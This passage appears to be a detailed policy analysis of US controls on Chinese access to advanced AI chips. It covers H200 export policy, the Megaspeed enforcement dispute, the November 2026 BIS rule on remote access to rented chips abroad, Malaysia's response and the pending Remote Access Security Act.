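While officials discussed keeping advanced chips from China, the administration also allowed some exports there. In 2025 it announced that it would loosen controls on the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind Blackwell, and in January 2026 it approved exports to China on certain conditions. The H200 has the same rated computing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, so a company in Hangzhou could hope to own better chips in China than the ones it was renting in Johor.

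After the United States approved sales, Lutnick told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that the Chinese "have not bought any as of today", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand*. He understood that China's cloud companies wanted the chips but that the central government had not let them buy. In May, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he knew nothing of the approvals and that such decisions belonged to Commerce. The policy of allowing sales in exchange for a 25 percent tariff was still in place on November 11, 2026, according to Caputo and Curi's (2026) Axios report, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*.

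The policy suggests that the administration did not simply want to deny China computing power. Caputo and Curi wrote that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips was good for national security. On this view, sales discourage China from developing alternatives and keep it dependent on American technology. A similar argument applies to renting, which also ties Chinese developers to Nvidia's hardware and leaves the chips outside China.

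There are reasons to allow H200 sales while restricting rentals. A licensed sale lets the United States choose the buyer, the chip and the terms, and collect a tariff. Before November 2026, it had no comparable control over a lease in Johor, where the tenant could be using Blackwell chips that the administration would not sell to China. These reasons would not persuade someone who thinks any large supply of computing power helps China's military.

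### The Megaspeed case and the dispute over enforcement

In the autumn of 2026, a dispute within the administration over enforcement became public. It centered on the Singaporean company Megaspeed. Senator Tom Cotton had asked Lutnick in October 2025 to investigate Megaspeed, which he described as a spin-off of a Chinese government-owned cloud company that had received billions of dollars' worth of American chips, according to SWARK Today's *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025).

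Commerce was already investigating. In a joint statement with Commerce on November 17, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce had opened the inquiry in 2024 after noticing signs of possible chip diversion. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officials to check how it was using its chips. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

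The two departments issued the statement to counter what they called inaccurate reporting. On November 9, the New York Times had reported that Commerce halted its inquiry in 2025 and passed the case to Justice after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators and said senior Commerce officials had agreed to it. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese account, reports Commerce's reply that those officials had not told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing and said it had hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation.

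Two days after the Times report, Caputo and Curi wrote that Trump had approved action against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips in May, in August and on November 5, 2026, while Lutnick and Kessler resisted. At a White House meeting that day, Bessent reportedly asked Lutnick why his department had not acted, particularly against Megaspeed, and the other officials present sided with Bessent. The group then went to see Trump, who told them to go ahead despite Lutnick's warning that the controls would start a trade war with China. Outside the Oval Office, Lutnick reportedly offered to "develop some options and come back". One source complained that nothing had happened since.

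Commerce spokesperson Kristen Eichamer denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. The joint statement the following week did not address them either, but it credited Lutnick's department with "excellent work" and noted that prosecutors under Trump had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations. Those charges are evidence of enforcement against smugglers, but they do not address the claim that Lutnick delayed measures the president had approved.

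Caputo and Curi relied on six high-level sources, some of whom had heard the discussions themselves. Most of the leaks about draft rules were less well sourced. But all six sources are anonymous, and those quoted are critical of Lutnick, so the account may leave out his best reasons for waiting, such as that publicly blacklisting a company could complicate a criminal investigation of it. As 吳 (2026) noted in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, the Financial Times and others had separately reported that Commerce delayed action against Megaspeed, which gives the claim of delay some support.

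On November 23, 18 days after the White House meeting, Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It also added six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS will apply a presumption of denial to license applications to supply any of the seven.

BIS listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not claim that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). One of the companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues. No criminal charges against Megaspeed had become public by then.

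After months of inaction, the listing came quickly, which fits the claim that someone had been holding it back. The remote-access rule, which BIS published on November 19, is weaker evidence for that claim. It amends ten parts of the federal regulations, so Commerce staff had probably been working on it well before November 5, whatever Lutnick was telling his colleagues. The action that Trump reportedly approved three times was against suspected diversion, so it is unclear whether he had also decided by then to restrict Chinese companies that rented chips lawfully.

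## The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS released its interim final rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later, when it appeared in the Federal Register. The rule required a license to supply chips that a Chinese company would rent in large numbers, even for ordinary commercial work.

### How the rule reaches rented chips

The new provision, § 744.24 of the EAR, restricts the supply of advanced AI chips rather than the rental of computing power. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers such a chip within a foreign country needs a license if they have knowledge that it is intended for a data center that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, and this approach did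 not require it to declare otherwise. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule does not entirely overturn that position but "materially narrows" it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the control "a logical extension" of the license requirement for chips sold to Chinese companies abroad. BIS had reviewed those sales with a presumption of denial, but it will review rentals case by case. It could therefore let a Chinese company rent chips that it would normally not let that company buy.

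The rule goes much further than the May 2025 policy statement, which applied only when someone knew that a model would serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. A seller now needs a license if it knows who the customer is and roughly how much computing power the customer will get, which is far easier to establish than a model's purpose. BIS also says it is concerned about the running of finished models, while the 2025 statement covered only training.

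Sellers and data centers must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. A Hangzhou company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, because the test is based on the ultimate parent. Renting from a Singaporean reseller that leases the chips from a data center operator in Johor doesn't avoid it either, because the rule also covers indirect access.

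The EAR often exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies cannot use that exemption here, so a covered American chip remains controlled even when it is built into a foreign-made server.

### Where the data center is

The rule applies to data centers "wherever located" and depends on the location of the customer's headquarters or parent. It covers a Japanese data center that rents to Tencent, but not one in Johor with only Malaysian and American customers. Some press reports got this wrong. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described restrictions on data centers "in countries under U.S. arms embargoes". *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026)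 described the scope correctly.

"Wherever located" probably does not include the United States. A chip sale between two American companies is neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country, so the control still seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

### The threshold and the Johor example

The control applies when the access exceeds 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it about 15,800 TPP. The 1,000 H100s in Johor total 15.8 million TPP, which exceeds the limit. About 760 H100s, or 95 standard eight-chip servers, are enough to exceed it. The newer B200 can perform about 2,250 trillion such operations per second, which gives it 36,000 TPP, so 334 chips, or 42 servers, are enough.

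The large rentals that reporters have described all far exceed the limit. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia would be about seven times the limit if they were B200s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s are 45 times the limit, and the cluster planned for ByteDance in Malaysia is more than 100 times.

The rule still leaves a Chinese company access to a fair amount of computing power. Chips totaling just under 12 million TPP, running at 40 percent of their rated speed, would perform about 10^25 operations in a year. That is a tenth of the training size at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted work on closed models, so these chips would need more than ten years to train a model at that threshold.

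A tenant could try to avoid the limit by splitting a rental among several data centers, but BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Five data centers with 700 H100s each would probably count as 3,500 chips if they trained one model together. Without such links, each would stay under the limit, but the tenant would have to give each one a separate job. Morrison Foerster regards the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for public comments, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027.

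The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The exception could matter a great deal because Alibaba and ByteDance both run very large systems of this kind. It is also hard to enforce, because the same chips can rank videos or train a language model. An inspector couldn't tell which they were doing from a chip count or a company's ownership records, so the operator would have to know what its tenant was running.

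### New tenants and existing ones

A data center can take on a Chinese tenant long after its chips arrive. Suppose the Johor operator bought its H100s for Malaysian customers and later rented all 1,000 to the Hangzhou company. No chip would move, but BIS would treat the new use as an in-country transfer, and the operator would need a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement applies even if the company that has the chips took no part in the original sale.

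Data centers that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days from November 19, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". If the Hangzhou company was already renting, the Johor operator could apply for a license or, presumably, cut the lease to fewer than 760 chips. If it did neither, it would risk losing its supply of new Nvidia hardware. BIS may have chosen this threat because a lease that continues involves no new export or transfer for it to license.

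Johnson described the 90 days as time for companies with pending chip sales, but shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions.

In the rule, BIS also made what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. If Wiley is right that the earlier controls did not bar such access, an ordinary lease from before the rule is hard to treat as a violation. BIS could still argue that a cluster built to order for one tenant, like ByteDance's, already needed a license because its chips were "for" a Chinese company. That argument is much weaker against an operator that bought general-purpose capacity and then found a Chinese customer. BIS also calls the new control an "extension", which suggests that the old one did not reach that far.

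### Licenses for five more countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS chose these countries because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, points out that the license requirement is not a ban.

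Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, can receive chips in the five countries without this license, but the exemption requires regular reporting. Stan writes that the exempt companies must file monthly reports, while Morrison Foerster writes that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report.

The Malaysian-owned operator in Johor now needs a license for every H100 it orders, even if all its tenants are Malaysian. An American company running the data center next door doesn't need one. But if the American company rented 1,000 H100s to the Hangzhou company, the remote-access control would still apply, because the exemption covers only the requirement for the five countries.

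BIS can now attach conditions to the licenses for most sales to local operators in Malaysia. It could, for example, approve a shipment to Johor on the condition that the operator rent nothing to Chinese companies, even below the 12 million threshold.

BIS also warned governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and may respond with import restrictions or a lower status in the American export control system.

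The final rule kept the license requirements for Malaysia and Thailand from the draft that Bloomberg described in July 2025, along with the plan to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time. The draft would also have temporarily exempted shippers from friendly countries, but the exemption in the final rule benefits only American companies and is based on who receives the chips rather than who ships them.

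### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

Eighteen months after BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it formally removed most of the rule from the EAR, including the worldwide license requirement and several of the license exceptions that went with it. BIS also deleted the unenforced control on model weights, so the Hangzhou company's engineers no longer need to consider it when they carry a trained model home.

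Morrison Foerster says BIS kept two parts. One is a license exception for manufacturing advanced chips, which could ease the worry about Southeast Asian packaging plants Bloomberg's sources mentioned in 2025. The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to certain chips made abroad with American technology. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so BIS needs this rule to control a shipment from Taiwan to Johor.

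BIS also tightened its rules for chip manufacturing. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data center chip unless it has grounds to conclude otherwise. The new rule gives foundries fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is based. The aim is to keep Chinese designers from having powerful chips made in third countries.

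### Who wrote the rule

BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and drafted the rule. It is strange for an agency to announce this about its own regulation. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

Before the release, two people familiar with the process said the Commerce Department was finalizing the rule, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. Both accounts can be true if Treasury and the council rewrote a text Commerce had started, or made the main decisions and left the drafting to BIS staff. BIS issued the rule under Commerce's legal authority and named two of its own officials to answer questions. The press release is solid evidence that Commerce wanted the public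 to credit or blame other parts of the government for the rule, but weaker evidence of who drafted its 132 pages.

Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. When asked to explain the tension between Treasury and Commerce, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood "both sides of it".

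### Congress and Malaysia respond

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the Select Committee on the CCP's press release *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). That description is more accurate than the title, because Chinese companies can still rent computing power below the threshold, run recommender systems and apply for licenses.

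Malaysia had been under pressure before the rule appeared. On November 12, its trade minister said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law could give Malaysian officials information about data center tenants, which their 2025 permit requirement for chip exports does not provide.

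After the rule came out, the minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they affect data center services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Bernama's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that the government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements. The rule was already public and about to take effect, so operators that waited for this notice would lose part of their 90 days.

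By November 24, Malaysia was also preparing an advisory for data center operators about US-blacklisted companies. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, Business Times, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor. The new control covers this sort of indirect access if it is large enough.

### Lost demand in Southeast Asia

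Malaysia has much to lose if Chinese tenants leave. It attracted RM123.5 billion of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reported that projects relying on Chinese demand for AI computing might be at risk. According to 박, former Malaysian deputy trade minister Ong Kian Ming told Bloomberg that he expected American restrictions to weaken demand at existing and new data centers in the region. He spoke shortly before BIS released the rule, so he was not responding to its final terms.

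Those terms are less strict than a ban. BIS can license large rentals, smaller ones need no remote-access license, and American cloud companies can keep bringing chips to Malaysia. The investment total also includes data centers built for Western customers, so it overstates how much money depends on China. The rule will mainly burden locally owned operators, which need a license to get chips at all and may have counted on Chinese tenants to fill their buildings.

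### Enforcement

BIS cannot inspect every data center that might have a Chinese tenant. The rule deals with this partly by making the companies that know who is renting legally responsible. In the case Huang and Lin described, a Malaysian data center asked its Chinese customer to come back as a Malaysian company. If the new rule had applied and the rental had been above the threshold, the chip supplier might have had a defense, but the data center would not, because it knew who the customer was regardless of the paperwork.

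In the five listed countries, BIS can also question a buyer before the chips ship. Elsewhere it may not get the chance. If a Japanese operator hides a Chinese tenant from its supplier, the supplier may see no reason to apply for a license, and BIS may never learn of the deal. The threat to restrict future exports gives operators a reason to be honest only if they think BIS is likely to find out.

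### A possible shift to Chinese chips

Another worry is that Chinese companies will respond by buying Chinese chips. Huang had argued that access to Nvidia's products discourages China from developing alternatives. By the same reasoning, a company that loses access to rented Blackwell chips may order from Huawei instead.

Some of that shift was already under way. The Financial Times found in 2025 that Chinese companies increasingly used domestic chips to run finished models but went abroad to train new ones. That suggests they did not yet consider domestic chips good enough for training, in which case losing the rentals would hurt them in the short run and give them a stronger reason to improve those chips. The administration has left Chinese companies some access to Nvidia hardware, through licensed H200 purchases and smaller rentals, and the new limits on foundries make it harder for Chinese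 designers to manufacture competing chips abroad. Chinese factories can still make more chips at home, so the rule's long-run downside depends heavily on how fast they can expand.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

Congress could give BIS power over remote access to chips, rather than over the chips themselves. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025, and the House passed it on January 12, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use, through the internet or cloud services, of items subject to the EAR.

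The difference matters most for chips in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill as an effort to apply export controls to some foreign access to American-hosted computing power. With that authority, BIS could require a license before a Chinese company rented chips in Virginia. It could also regulate an existing lease in Johor directly, without waiting for a new export or transfer and without threatening the operator's future chip supplies.

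The bill would also settle doubts about how much authority existing law gives BIS. It would not restrict any rentals until BIS wrote regulations under it, which could be looser or stricter than the November rule. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) advised cloud companies to expect closer scrutiny of foreign users, especially those with possible ties to China.

The sponsors and cosponsors of the Senate version, S. 3519, are Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. When the rule came out, the Associated Press reported that senators were considering separate proposals to have Commerce track AI chips and to let Congress review licenses for selling them to China.
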